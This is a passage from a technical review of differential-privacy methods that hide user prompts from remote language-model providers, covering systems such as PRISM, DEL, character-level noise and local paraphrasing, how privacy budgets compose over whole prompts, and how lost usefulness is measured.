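Zhan, Shen and colleagues, in *PRISM*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, use a local model in the same way but try to avoid noise wherever possible. The device first looks for names, places, diagnoses and similar details, and gives each a weight for sensitivity. It treats the details as private if the prompt mentions a person or uses words like "I". "Which country is Tokyo located in?" therefore contains nothing to protect, while a plan to travel to Tokyo alone does. A small classifier then chooses one of three routes:

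- Harmless prompts go to the remote model unchanged.
- Highly sensitive prompts stay on the device, and the local model answers them.
- For prompts in between, the device perturbs the sensitive details, the remote model writes a short outline of an answer, and the local model expands the outline using the original prompt.

The middle route applies randomized response to each detail twice. The first draw may change the detail's category, and the second chooses a value from that category's list. In one example, a prompt about a trip to New York in August with a friend called Alice becomes one about Bibury Town in 2006 with a friend called Monday. The outline has to be general enough to still apply after such changes.

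The two draws share the budget ε according to the detail's sensitivity weight w, which lies between 0 and 1:

ε₁ = ε · w / (w + (1 − w) · α), and ε₂ = ε − ε₁

Here ε₁ is the budget for the category, ε₂ is the budget for the value, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. The formula gives sensitive details such as names less protection for their category, because a larger budget means less noise, although Zhan and colleagues say it gives them more. At w = 1, the category gets the whole budget and the value gets none, so the device tends to replace a name with a random name. At w = 0, the category gets no budget and becomes completely random, which turns a harmless nationality into a date or a price. Names are still well hidden, but some of the nonsense in the perturbed prompts comes from details that hardly needed protection.

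Zhan and colleagues tested PRISM on 160 prompts about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Method | Quality | Time per prompt | Energy used by the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote model only, no privacy | 8.14 | 5.1 s | 296 J |
| PRISM | 6.88 | 7.9 s | 687 J |
| Noise on the sensitive details, then local repair | 5.94 | 21.2 s | 1,771 J |
| Noise on every token, then local repair | 5.72 | 20.6 s | 1,708 J |
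| Local model only | 5.09 | 17.8 s | 1,574 J |

PRISM was better and faster than the other private methods, but the paper reports only averages over all three routes, so it is unclear how well denoising works on the middle route. A quarter of the prompts were general-knowledge questions, which PRISM can send to the remote model without any noise, and this raises quality and saves time. Quality also stayed about the same from ε = 0.01 to ε = 100. At ε = 0.01 the replacements are almost random, so the routing and the local model probably account for much of the result, and the outline for less.

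Seven of the eight combinations of remote and local models scored between 6.9 and 7.2, so the choice of local model usually made little difference. The exception was GPT-4o with TinyLlama, the smallest local model at 1.1 billion parameters, which scored 5.3.

### DEL: the server learns to read noisy input

Gu and colleagues designed their system, DEL, to avoid local models. The server corrects for the noise, and the system also needs less of it. Privacy noise grows with the number of values it has to hide, so the device first compresses each token embedding to a thirty-second of its size, which for Llama3-8B means from 4,096 numbers to 128. The provider trains the compressor and a matching decompressor on public web text, then gives the compressor to users.

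The device then rounds each number at random, and the rounding itself supplies the noise. In the simplest version, the device sends one bit per number. Every compressed number v lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and the device sends either +A or −A, where A is a larger value that sets the privacy level. It sends +A with probability

(A + v) / 2A

With A = 0.5, a value of 0.05 becomes +0.5 in 55% of cases and −0.5 in 45%. For a value of −0.05, the probabilities are swapped. The average result equals the original value, but one bit gives little information about that value. Versions with more bits make several such draws and send the total.

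Gu and colleagues state the guarantee in Gaussian DP, which uses a parameter μ instead of ε. It compares the attacker's task to deciding which of two bell curves a random number came from, where both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart. In the one-bit example, a token's 128 numbers give a μ of about 2.3, and an attacker choosing between the two most different tokens could be right up to 87% of the time. The experiments with Llama3-8B used μ from 20 to 60. Curves that far apart barely overlap, so the formal guarantee means little at these settings, and Gu and colleagues compared methods by attack success rate instead.

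On the server, the decompressor restores the vectors to full size, and the server puts 100 extra vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of them. A soft prompt works like an instruction, except that training sets its numbers directly and they need not correspond to any words. Gu and colleagues trained it to make the model predict text correctly from noisy input, and left the model itself unchanged. The soft prompt gives the model general information about what noisy messages look like, but it can't remove the noise from a particular message, since the server has no record of that noise.

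The effect on perplexity was dramatic. The table shows results for Llama3-8B on Wikipedia text.

| μ | No soft prompt | Soft prompt trained at the same μ | Soft prompt trained at μ = 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4,280 | 32.1 | 35.9 |
| 52 | 2,739 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 60 | 1,999 | 13.3 | 13.5 |

One soft prompt therefore works for users with different privacy settings. Compression was just as important, since without it perplexity at μ = 52 was 304 even with a soft prompt.

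DEL's coherence depended heavily on the privacy level, unlike InferDPT's. With Llama3-8B on Wikipedia text, DEL scored 0.562 when the attack recovered 2% of the tokens, 0.720 at 10% and 0.783 at 20%. The model scored 0.773 on clean text. Privacy noise can't make a model better, so the extra 0.01 at 20% most likely arose because Gu and colleagues had trained the soft prompt on text from the same collection as the test. When they trained it on general web text instead, the score at 20% was 0.756.

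DEL does not use the clean text after adding noise, so the quality of its answer comes from the remote model working on the noisy message. The source of the quality is less certain for the local repairs. However, DEL needs a cooperative provider, which must train the compressor, decompressor and soft prompt and accept compressed vectors as input.

### Scrambled letters: the remote model restores what it recognizes

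*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* also relies on the server to repair the text but needs nothing extra from the provider. The device applies randomized response to every character except spaces. With 94 printable characters to choose from, keeping half of the characters takes an ε of about 4.5, far less than with a whole vocabulary. But the budgets add up over the letters of a word, so a six-letter word at ε = 5.5 per character uses a total of 33.

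In one test, GPT-4o mini had to restore and summarize 1,304 medical records. The next table shows how many words it restored exactly. Sensitive words are those the dataset marks as names, places, contact details or record numbers.

| ε per character | Chance that a character survives | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 49% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 61% | 43% | 6% |
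| 5.5 | 72% | 70% | 18% |
| 6 | 81% | 83% | 34% |
| 6.5 | 88% | 89% | 64% |
| 7 | 92% | 92% | 74% |

The method is useful only in a narrow range of ε. At ε = 5.5, the summaries were about 80% similar to summaries of the original records, and fewer than a fifth of the sensitive words were recovered. At the next higher ε, a third were recovered. A six-character string of random symbols would remain unchanged at ε = 5.5 about 15% of the time by chance, so most of the recovered sensitive words were probably ones that the noise had barely changed.

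Asking the model to try again at ε = 5.5 raised the share of sensitive words restored only slightly, from 17.9% to 19.3%. But *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* acknowledges that the model will restore sensitive words it has often seen, such as the names of famous people, and argues that exposing these does less harm because they are widely known.

### What the user's device has to run

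The designs ask very different things of the user's device.

| Design | What runs on the device | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Split-and-Denoise | Embedding table and a denoiser of three to six layers | 0.03 seconds for 128 tokens with BERT Base |
| HiddenEcho | Embedding table and a narrow network that the user trains | 108 seconds per pass over 1,225 training articles, compared with 95 for noise alone |
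| InferDPT | A language model of about 3.9 GB | 3.6 seconds per 100 tokens, on top of 2.8 for the remote model |
| PRISM | A detector and a language model of 1.1 to 3.5 billion parameters | 7.9 seconds and 687 joules per prompt |
| DEL | Embedding table and a small compressor | No language model on the device |
| Scrambled letters | A random number generator | Almost none |

In the comparison, Split-and-Denoise was much faster than encrypted computation, in which the server works on data that it can't read. The two encrypted systems took 420 and 2,021 seconds for the same text. Mai and colleagues measured all these times on a workstation graphics card, so an ordinary laptop would be slower. With the largest version of GPT-2, Split-and-Denoise saved the user about 95% of the computation needed to run the whole model locally.

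Their figure for network traffic, 0.00014 MB per text, can't be right, because a text of 128 tokens with 768 numbers each takes about 0.4 MB at the usual 32 bits per number. For larger models the traffic is a burden, and 1,024 tokens for Llama3-8B take more than 16 MB. DEL's compression would reduce that to about 64 kB at four bits per number. HiddenEcho also sends data back from the server, and choosing only the most influential layers cut this from 10.5 to 1.5 MiB per batch on the BBC News task.

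Tong and colleagues concede that InferDPT is unsuitable for very small devices such as smartwatches. More capable devices are a bigger problem for it, because a device that can run the extraction model can also answer the prompt itself without sending anything. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Llama2-7B on its own scored 0.772 on Wikipedia text. DEL, with Llama3-8B on the server, beat that score only at the setting where an attacker recovered a fifth of the tokens.

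## What the privacy guarantee covers when a whole prompt is sent

For most of the methods described so far, the privacy budget applies to a single word or token, but a user sends a whole prompt. Under the composition rule, the budgets of all its words add up. At ε = 3 per word, a 100-word prompt has a total budget of 300.

The protection the guarantee gives depends on how many words an observer wants to learn about. Suppose the observer is deciding between two prompts of the same length that initially seem equally likely. Words the prompts share don't help tell them apart, so only the words that differ count towards the bound. The table assumes ordinary local DP with independent noise on each word.

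| Words that differ | Total ε for those words | Largest possible change in the observer's odds | How sure the observer may become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 3 | 9 | 8,100 times | 99.99% |
| 10 | 30 | 10^13 times | Practically certain |
| 100 | 300 | 10^130 times | Practically certain |

Hiding a prompt's subject usually means hiding several words. A prompt about asthma may contain the words "asthma", "inhaler" and "wheezing", and three such words are enough that the privacy bound no longer rules out an observer becoming nearly certain of the subject.

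The totals are worst cases, but randomized response can come close to them. Suppose each of the 100 words has only one possible alternative. At ε = 3 per word, randomized response keeps a word 95% of the time, so about 95 words in the output match the true prompt and 5 match the prompt made of the alternatives. Someone choosing between the two prompts would almost certainly pick the right one. To bring the total for the whole prompt down to 3, the device would have to use ε = 0.03 for each word, which would keep only about 51 of the 100 words.

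Under metric DP, the bound on total privacy loss is the sum over all positions of ε times the distance between the two possible words. *STAMP* (2026), which gives different budgets to different groups of words, states its guarantee for a whole text in this form. In 300-dimensional GloVe, the average distance between a word and its nearest neighbour is 5.8. If every word in a 100-word prompt is replaced by its nearest neighbour, the two prompts are about 580 apart, and at ε = 10 the bound is about 5,800.

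Differential privacy was designed to protect one person's record in a database, and a text has no obvious equivalent. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2022), in *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing*, point out that the "database" could be a collection of documents by different people or a single document made of words. Word-by-word methods treat the document as the database. They give the user plausible deniability, because an observer can't be sure a given word was the original, but they don't stop the observer from drawing conclusions about the writer.

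### The critique that changed the debate

*The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) shows that replacing words one for one reveals the length of the prompt. An observer who sees 100 words can rule out every prompt of any other length. Differential privacy across prompts of different lengths would therefore hold only with δ = 1, which allows the guarantee to fail every time. For this reason, designers limit the guarantee to texts of equal length.

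Their second objection is that metric DP hides the growth of the budget inside the distance. They compare "Today I feel great" with "I feel great today", and then "Today I feel great and will get a coffee" with "I feel great and will get a coffee today". Each pair differs only in the position of "today", but in the longer pair more words stand opposite a different word. The distance is therefore larger and the bound looser, although the stated ε is the same.

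One-for-one replacement also preserves much of the sentence structure. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) includes a restaurant review perturbed with the noise-and-search method at ε = 8. An $8 cocktail, normally $12, became a $9 cocktail, normally $14. The $3.25 club soda and the seared tuna were unchanged, and the reviewer's remarks stayed in the same order. Other researchers have identified authors from sentence structure alone.

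Mattern and colleagues then tested whether the noise hides who wrote a text. They took 10,000 film reviews by ten people and trained BERT, as the attacker, to identify who wrote each one. Earlier tests had mostly trained the attacker on unperturbed text, but anyone can run a published method on their own texts and train on the results. The table shows scores on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

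| Version of the reviews | Author, attacker trained on original text | Author, attacker trained on perturbed text | Positive or negative review, trained on perturbed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Noise and search, ε = 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Noise and search, ε = 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Paraphrase by a local model | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.62 to 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.43 |

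At ε = 10, the noise lowered the better-prepared attacker's score by 8%, but it lowered the score of the classifier doing the legitimate task, judging the reviews, by 27%. These attackers had about 1,000 reviews by each author to learn from, so a provider trying to identify a stranger from one prompt would do much worse. But a provider may hold thousands of prompts from a regular customer.

### Why equal values of ε mean different things

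The value of ε in metric privacy depends on an arbitrary unit of distance. *Matching Under Metric Privacy* (2026) notes that switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every distance by 100 and divides ε by 100 without changing the protection. The same applies to the scale of word vectors, so *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) says that a paper must state the metric and its scale along with ε.

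Meisenbacher, Nandakumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy*, ran seven word-by-word methods on the same text with the same GloVe vectors. On a film review cut to 20 words, at ε = 5, the noise-and-search method changed every word, while TEM, which draws replacements with the exponential mechanism, changed none.

Even the same method can give very different results at the same ε. At ε = 1, SanText kept 16 of the 20 words in this benchmark, but Wu and colleagues found that it kept only about 1% of the original word sequence. The two teams probably used different code or scaled the vectors differently.

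Papers also state ε for different amounts of text. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, compared six programs that rewrite text under local DP. Two of them, ADePT and DP-BART, add noise to a vector for a whole sentence and state ε for the sentence, while three others state it for each token. At a stated ε of 1,000, ADePT turned a product review into a string of unrelated words, while DP-Prompt, by Utpala and colleagues, returned the review almost word for word, including the writer's request not to share their name or email address.

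The programs were compared on one scale by giving an attacker the rewritten text and two candidate originals. If the attacker picks the right one 95% of the time, the true ε is at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Measured this way, ε was close to zero for ADePT and DP-BART, even at stated budgets of 1,000 and more, and much higher for the other programs.

An attack measures only a lower limit on leakage, since a better attack may find more. The result also reflects any damage the program does to the text by accident. When the attacker compared the noisy vectors inside ADePT and DP-BART instead of the text decoded from them, it could pick the right original almost every time at the weaker noise levels. Much of the apparent protection came from a decoder that couldn't turn the vector back into the review. A device that sent the vector itself would lose that protection.

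*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) instead converts the budgets to a common total, dividing 150 by the number of tokens and by the largest distance between any two vectors. If all vectors have length 1, no two are more than 2 apart, so a 100-token prompt gets ε = 0.75 per unit of distance. The conversion allows a fair comparison, but a total of 150 still allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of about 10^65 between two prompts.

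### Fixing the total and spending it unevenly

Given this arithmetic, it seems better to choose the budget for the document first and then divide it among the words. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes, 2025) gave every text in a collection the same total, so a long text gets more noise per word than a short one. For Yelp reviews, which average 181 words, it set totals of 18 to 181 for *1-Diffractor*, which moves words along sorted lists.

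They also divided the total privacy budget unevenly among the words. Their program scores how revealing each word is, using measures such as whether it is a name and how much the meaning of the text changes without it. More revealing words get a smaller share of the budget and so more noise.

Dividing the same total privacy budget unevenly protected better than dividing it evenly against programs that guess a writer's identity or gender in 15 of 18 tests, and in 13 of 18 when those programs had trained on perturbed text. The texts nearly always became less useful, especially with DP-BART at a total budget of 1,500. In that case, the score for naming the author of a Yelp review fell from 68 to 39 out of 100, and the score for sorting BBC articles by topic fell from 93 to 33.

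Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes (2026), in *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, extended the idea by also changing which units receive noise. Their programs can treat a phrase such as "all over the world" as one unit with one replacement. This requires fewer random draws, and it obscures the length of the text because a phrase can become a single word. They tested 180 set-ups, with total privacy budgets from 5 to 935, and no combination of text splitting and budget distribution was best throughout.

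The composition rule requires budgets that don't depend on the private text, but here the program calculates the uneven budgets from that text. A different text would get different amounts of noise at the same positions, so the sum of the budgets no longer bounds how far the output probabilities for two texts can diverge. An observer who sees a word that doesn't fit its sentence can also suspect that the program judged the original word to be sensitive.

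### Conversations

Chat software often resends the whole conversation with each new message. *CAMP* (2026), a system for masking personal details in conversations, points out that anything left unprotected in an early message therefore reaches the provider again on every later turn. Resending also weakens the protection that noise gives if the device draws new noise each time.

Suppose a user writes ten messages of 100 words at ε = 3 per word, and each new message is sent with all the earlier ones. The first message goes out ten times, the second nine times, and so on. If the device adds fresh noise each time, the total privacy budget is 16,500. If it stores the noisy version of each message and resends that copy, the total is 3,000, because copying a noisy text is post-processing and uses no additional budget. DP3 does the same for single words with its mapping table, but this reveals which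 words repeat.

### Paraphrasing with a local model

Mattern and colleagues proposed a different method, in which a language model on the user's device paraphrases the prompt. The device sends only the paraphrase, which can differ from the original in length and sentence structure. The guarantee can then cover prompts of any length.

The randomness comes from the way a language model writes. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score u, and the program draws the next token with a probability proportional to

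exp(u / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. This is the exponential mechanism, with the model's own scores as the scoring function. Setting u/T equal to ε · u / 2Δ gives ε = 2Δ/T. Raw scores have no fixed limits, so the program clips them to a range from b₁ to b₂. Changing the prompt can then change a score by at most b₂ − b₁. For a paraphrase of n tokens, the total budget is

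2n(b₂ − b₁) / T

The privacy budget used depends on the length of the paraphrase, not the prompt, so a short summary uses less of the budget than a full rewrite.

The first version needed a model trained to paraphrase, whereas DP-Prompt asks an ordinary language model for a paraphrase. In *DP-GTR*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured the range of several models' scores, then calculated the privacy budget per token for each model. The total budget for a 100-token paraphrase is 100 times the budget per token.

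| Rewriting model | ε per token at T = 1 | Total for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.4 | 1,940 |
| FLAN-T5 | 53.4 | 5,340 |
| GPT-2 | 176 | 17,600 |

The models differ mainly because their scores cover different ranges, about 10 units wide for Llama and 88 for GPT-2.

A much smaller budget would make the output useless. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and the model gives the right one the highest possible score and all the others the lowest. To draw the right token half of the time, the program needs an ε of about 21 per token, or 2,100 for 100 tokens. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) ran DP-Prompt with scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, which lowered ε to between 1.14 and 1.6 per token. At those settings, the best token can be only about twice as likely as the worst, so the chance of drawing it is at most about 1 in 14,000. The paraphrase must be close to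 random tokens, although the formal total ε for 100 tokens is still at least 114.

Some published results don't fit this arithmetic. Mattern and colleagues describe clipping scores to between 0 and 1 and report results at ε = 0.05, which by their definition means T = 20. With these settings, the most likely token could be at most 5% more likely than the least likely one, so the output would be gibberish. But their paraphrases scored slightly better than the original reviews on a measure of fluency. The experiments probably drew tokens some other way, such as from a short list of the most likely ones.

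Language models commonly draw each token from a short list, and one widely used software library defaults to the 40 highest-scoring tokens. Utpala and colleagues warn that this voids the privacy guarantee, because different prompts produce different lists. When they tried it with FLAN-T5 at the highest temperature, the score for classifying film reviews as positive or negative rose from 0.40 to 0.67, and the score for identifying the author rose from 0.05 to 0.23.

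Their best results came from GPT-3.5, which fully preserved the reviews' sentiment and lowered the attackers' success. But GPT-3.5 runs on OpenAI's servers, so the user would first have to send OpenAI the unprotected text. They acknowledge that this defeats the purpose of local DP and included GPT-3.5 to show what a strong paraphraser could do.

The researchers also couldn't clip GPT-3.5's scores, because they had no access to them. They argue that the guarantee still holds because a computer can store only numbers of limited size. For the open models, they used a number format whose largest value is 65,504. At T = 1, this gives an ε of about 262,000 per token, which is too large to provide meaningful privacy.

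DP-GTR uses paraphrases to find out what a prompt reveals. The device writes ten of them and counts the words they share, apart from common ones such as "the". A word that appears in most of them is probably either central to the request or a name that the model can't easily change. The device then gives a language model the most fluent paraphrase as an example, lists the ten most frequent words as forbidden, and asks for a new version of the question. It sends only that version.

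Li and colleagues tested the method on 200 multiple-choice common-sense questions, with GPT-3.5 as the rewriter. The overlap between the words sent and the original words was 30%, compared with 50% for DP-Prompt, and answer accuracy was 54%, compared with 63%. On questions about scanned documents, the overlap was 44%, compared with 57% for DP-Prompt, with little loss in answer quality.

The formal privacy budget, however, is ten times as large for ten paraphrases as for one, so ten 100-token paraphrases by Llama at T = 1 have a total ε of 19,400. The real leak is probably far smaller, because the provider sees one short question and not the ten drafts. In that case, the evidence for privacy is the measured word overlap, and ε adds almost nothing to it.

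### Where a document guarantee still means something

Under ordinary local DP, if a single word is perturbed at ε = 1, an observer who thought two words equally likely can become at most 73% sure of either, before taking the rest of the sentence into account. Similar protection for the whole prompt would require the total ε across its words to be about 1, and few papers test totals that small.

Some small total budgets still allow a large privacy loss. The lowest budget that Meisenbacher and colleagues set for a collection of short reviews in 2025 was about 5, or 0.1 for each word. But *1-Diffractor* measures distance in places on a list, so at 0.1 the privacy loss between two words 1,000 places apart can reach 100. DP-BART guarantees ordinary differential privacy for whole documents. At a total budget of 500, it scored 41 out of 100 for sorting BBC articles into five topics, compared with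 99 for the original articles, and the bound still allowed the probability of the same output to differ between two documents by a factor of about 10^217.

DP-Forward, which adds noise once for the whole text, comes closest to a document guarantee that is both meaningful and useful. But even at ε = 8, where it still classified most film reviews correctly, the bound allows the same output to be about 3,000 times as likely for one text as for another. The method works with this much noise because its output only has to show whether a review is positive or negative. A user who wants an answer about a contract or a set of symptoms has to send much more information, and the privacy budget for the whole prompt limits how much can get through.

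## How much usefulness is lost, and how it is measured

Published estimates of how much usefulness is lost to noise range from almost none to almost all, partly because researchers measure different things. Noise that barely affects how well a program tells positive film reviews from negative ones may make a question about a contract unanswerable.

### Four measures

Classification accuracy is the most common measure. Researchers have a model sort texts into categories, then compare its scores on the original and perturbed versions. Each text has one correct label, so the result is easy to check. But a few surviving words can be enough for the model to get the label right. In many experiments, researchers also train the classifier on text perturbed in the same way, but a commercial chatbot has had no such training.

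A second measure is the cosine similarity between the embeddings that an encoder produces for the original and perturbed texts. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. The measure needs no task or labels, but it depends on the encoder. Carpentier and colleagues tried three encoders and rejected two because those two scored text perturbed at ε = 1 as similar to genuine English. Even with a good encoder, one wrong digit in an account number hardly changes the score for a whole page.

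Tests of generated text often score how fluent it is or how well it follows from the opening. Neither score measures whether the text is true. ChatGPT's sentence about a patient "diagnosed in Evanston" was fluent but no longer mentioned the depression.

Comparing a model's answers to the clean and perturbed prompts comes closest to measuring what a user loses. Researchers score the similarity of the two answers or have another model judge how well they agree. However, the answer to the clean prompt may itself be wrong, and a judge may overlook a wrong detail in an otherwise good answer.

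Two measures can give conflicting results for the same output. In the test with scrambled medical records, the summaries stayed 80% similar to the clean ones even when the model failed to restore 30% of the ordinary words. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* explains that exact matching counts harmless variants as failures, such as a missing hyphen in "43-year-old". The summary score can miss serious errors, because a summary that omits a dosage can still be about the same patient.

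### One review, two questions

A film review from the 2024 benchmark by Meisenbacher and colleagues shows how much the loss of usefulness depends on the question asked about the text. The reviewer fell asleep from boredom ten minutes before the end and apologizes for giving the film a 1. The benchmark's preparation step removed the numbers and common words. The truncated Gumbel mechanism, which draws each replacement from a short list of similar words, then perturbed the remaining 20 words at ε = 1.

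| Original word | Replacement |
|---|---|
| sorry | embarrassed |
| movie | filmed |
| asleep (first time) | awake |
| fell asleep | dropped woke |
| bored | tired |

"Embarrassed" and "tired" still suggest a bad review, so a classifier would probably label it correctly. Across all the reviews, this mechanism scored 82% at ε = 1, compared with 85% without noise. But a chatbot asked whether the reviewer stayed awake would probably answer yes. It couldn't give the rating, because the preparation step deleted it before any noise was added.

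*Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) scored factual questions separately, though it used a language model to replace personal details with invented ones and did not add calibrated noise. The sentiment label stayed the same in every conversation, and the topic barely changed. Depending on the model that made the replacements, 5% or 7% of the answers to factual questions were wrong. Calibrated noise damages text far more, so it should widen the gap between how well sentiment and facts survive.

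### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some loss is unavoidable. If the message revealed nothing about the prompt, the server's answer couldn't depend on the prompt, and the user would lose everything the prompt contributed. In *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried to express this as an inequality.

They start with an attacker who guesses the prompt's tokens over I rounds. With tokens treated as vectors, the extent of recovery from a message w is

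R(w) = 1 − (1/I) · Σᵢ ‖ (1/n) · Σₘ (gᵢₘ − tₘ) ‖ / Ω

where n is the number of tokens, tₘ is the true token at position m, gᵢₘ is the attacker's guess at it in round i, and Ω is the largest possible distance between two tokens. Privacy leakage, ε_p, is the average recovery from the protected prompt minus the average recovery from a random one. Despite the symbol, it isn't a privacy budget. Utility loss, ε_u, is the average score on a task with the clean prompt minus the average score with the protected one.

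The definition of recovery averages the errors over all positions before measuring the length of the result, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. An attacker who guessed the right words in the wrong order would therefore get a perfect score.

The theorem compares three probability distributions: P for clean prompts, P̃ for protected prompts and P̌ for random ones. Total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The theorem states that

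(C₂/C₁) · ε_p + ε_u ≥ C₂ · TV(P, P̌)

The proof has three steps:

1. Leakage is at least C₁ · TV(P̃, P̌), so a protected prompt that looks different from a random one leaks something.
2. Utility loss is at least C₂ · TV(P, P̃), so a protected prompt that looks different from a clean one costs something.
3. By the triangle inequality, the two distances add up to at least TV(P, P̌), and no protection method can change that distance.

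With hypothetical values of C₁ = 0.5, C₂ = 0.2 and TV(P, P̌) = 0.9, a method with no leakage would lose at least 0.18 in utility, and a method with no utility loss would leak at least 0.45.

The argument depends mainly on its first two steps, and both make strong assumptions. C₂ is half of α, which describes how far most protected prompts fall short of the best possible score. Zhang and colleagues assume that α is above zero, meaning that noise makes most protected prompts noticeably worse. For a task such as sorting reviews, many protected prompts may do as well as the original, and then the assumption fails. α also depends on the protection method, so the theorem doesn't set one limit for all methods. A better method could have a smaller α, which would lower the limit.

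For leakage, they assume that the attacker's average error shrinks over successive rounds. They support this with results about optimizers used for gradient matching, an attack on systems in which a server receives training updates. But a chatbot provider receives noisy words instead, and more rounds of guessing can't recover information that the noise has destroyed. They also assume that any protected prompt helps the attacker more than any random one, by a fixed proportion. But under differential privacy, a protected prompt and a random one can be the same noisy text, in which case they help the attacker equally.

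The experiment tested the direction of the trade-off but not the constants. Zhang and colleagues ran InferDPT, the system in which a local model rewrites the remote model's reply, with GPT-3.5 as the remote model and 24 noise levels. GPT-3.5's guesses didn't align with the original tokens, so they replaced their own definition of recovery with cosine similarity. Less noise meant more leakage and better text, as expected. But leakage reached only about 0.006 on a scale up to 1, and at some settings it was negative, which the first step of the proof rules out. The theorem supports the general intuition, but users can't use it to predict how much quality a prompt will lose at a given privacy budget.

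### Comparisons across methods

Only tests of several methods on the same task can show how large the loss is. The 2024 benchmark was an early attempt at this, with two tasks. The table gives accuracy with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for four of the benchmark's seven methods. Random guessing would score 50% on the film reviews and 25% on the news articles, which had four topics.

| Method | Film reviews, ε = 1 | Film reviews, ε = 10 | News topics, ε = 1 | News topics, ε = 10 |
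|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and search | 51% | 75% | 51% | 82% |
| SanText | 71% | 69% | 73% | 74% |
| TEM | 50% | 83% | 60% | 82% |
| Truncated Gumbel | 82% | 81% | 83% | 85% |
| No noise | 85% | 85% | 84% | 84% |

Perturbed text beat the clean baseline in 17 of the benchmark's 126 results, 13 of them on news topics. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that noise might make a classifier more robust. They trained a new classifier on each method's output, using an LSTM, an older and weaker kind of neural network. A weak classifier's performance has less room to fall than a modern model's, so the benchmark probably understates how much usefulness is lost.

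They also combined usefulness and privacy into a single score, and the ranking of methods changed with the weight given to each. The Gumbel method ranked best when accuracy counted for three quarters of the score and lower when privacy did. One of the five privacy measures was the similarity between the original and perturbed texts, which rises when a method changes the text less. They acknowledge that similarity isn't strictly a measure of privacy and call for an agreed set of measures.

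*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) provides a harder test, comparing methods on medical diagnosis and legal questions after converting their privacy budgets to a common total. In its own method, PPFT, a small encoder on the user's device processes the prompt, averages the results in groups of four tokens, adds noise and sends the resulting vectors to the provider. The provider trains its model to answer from such vectors. PrivacyRestore removes the sensitive phrases and compensates for their absence inside the model.

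| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and search | 28% | 26% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 38% | 26% |
| PrivacyRestore | 63% | 45% |
| PPFT | 73% | 57% |
| PPFT without noise | 93% | 76% |

A method that kept most of its accuracy on film reviews and news at ε = 10 lost more than two-thirds of it on these medical questions. The questions list a patient's symptoms and history, so replacing two or three words can change which illness they suggest. PPFT did much better, but it scored only 35% without its training on medical and legal questions. Much of its lead therefore came from the provider's cooperation. The scoring was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it contained the right text anywhere.

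In a comparison on summaries, character noise preserved more of the summary's meaning than one word-by-word method at the same level of protection. Masking personal details with Presidio also kept the summaries useful, but it has no setting for adjusting the level of privacy.

### The value of a detail depends on the request

Average scores hide large differences between prompts. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 384 prompts with exactly five sensitive statements each and removed one statement at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the full and shortened prompts, and a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored both answers.

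| Kind of request | Statement removed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a task | Social and family relations | −14.25 |
| Personal conversation | Social and family relations | −2.07 |
| Personal conversation | Health | −5.78 |
| Carrying out a task | Health | +0.19 |
| Looking up information | Finances | +0.56 |

The points are on the reward model's own scale, so how the rows compare matters more than the size of the numbers. Details about a person's family may be essential for an invitation list but irrelevant in a chat about their mood. The small gains in the last two rows suggest that an unneeded detail can distract the model. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't account for such gains, because it assumes that any protection reduces usefulness.

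Liu and colleagues then replaced the statements with invented ones instead of removing them. For health details in task requests, replacement was 14.04 points worse than removal, because the model based its answer on a false illness. In personal conversation, replacement was 1.64 points better, since the model could still respond with sympathy to a made-up complaint. Differentially private noise on words nearly always replaces a detail rather than removing it, so in task requests, changing "asthma" to "bronchitis" may be worse than deleting the word.

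Pairs of details also interact. Removing a health statement together with one about interests or beliefs reduced usefulness by 6.05 points more than the sum of the two separate losses, perhaps because one often explains the other. For some pairs the effect depended strongly on the request, and one combination had an interaction of +47.8 points. With 384 prompts spread over many combinations, such an extreme value may come from only a few prompts.

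Liu and colleagues used these results to train Veilmind-4B, a local model that keeps, removes or replaces each detail and later puts the details back into the answer. It has no formal privacy guarantee. In the setting that favours usefulness, a judge model rated 87% of the answers at least as good as the answer to the original prompt. Even in the setting that favours privacy, 41% of the sensitive statements reached the remote model.

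### Predicting the loss before sending

If the loss varies so much from prompt to prompt, users would want to know it before they send a prompt. A paid service charges even for useless answers, and resending the same prompt with less and less noise gives the provider several versions to compare.

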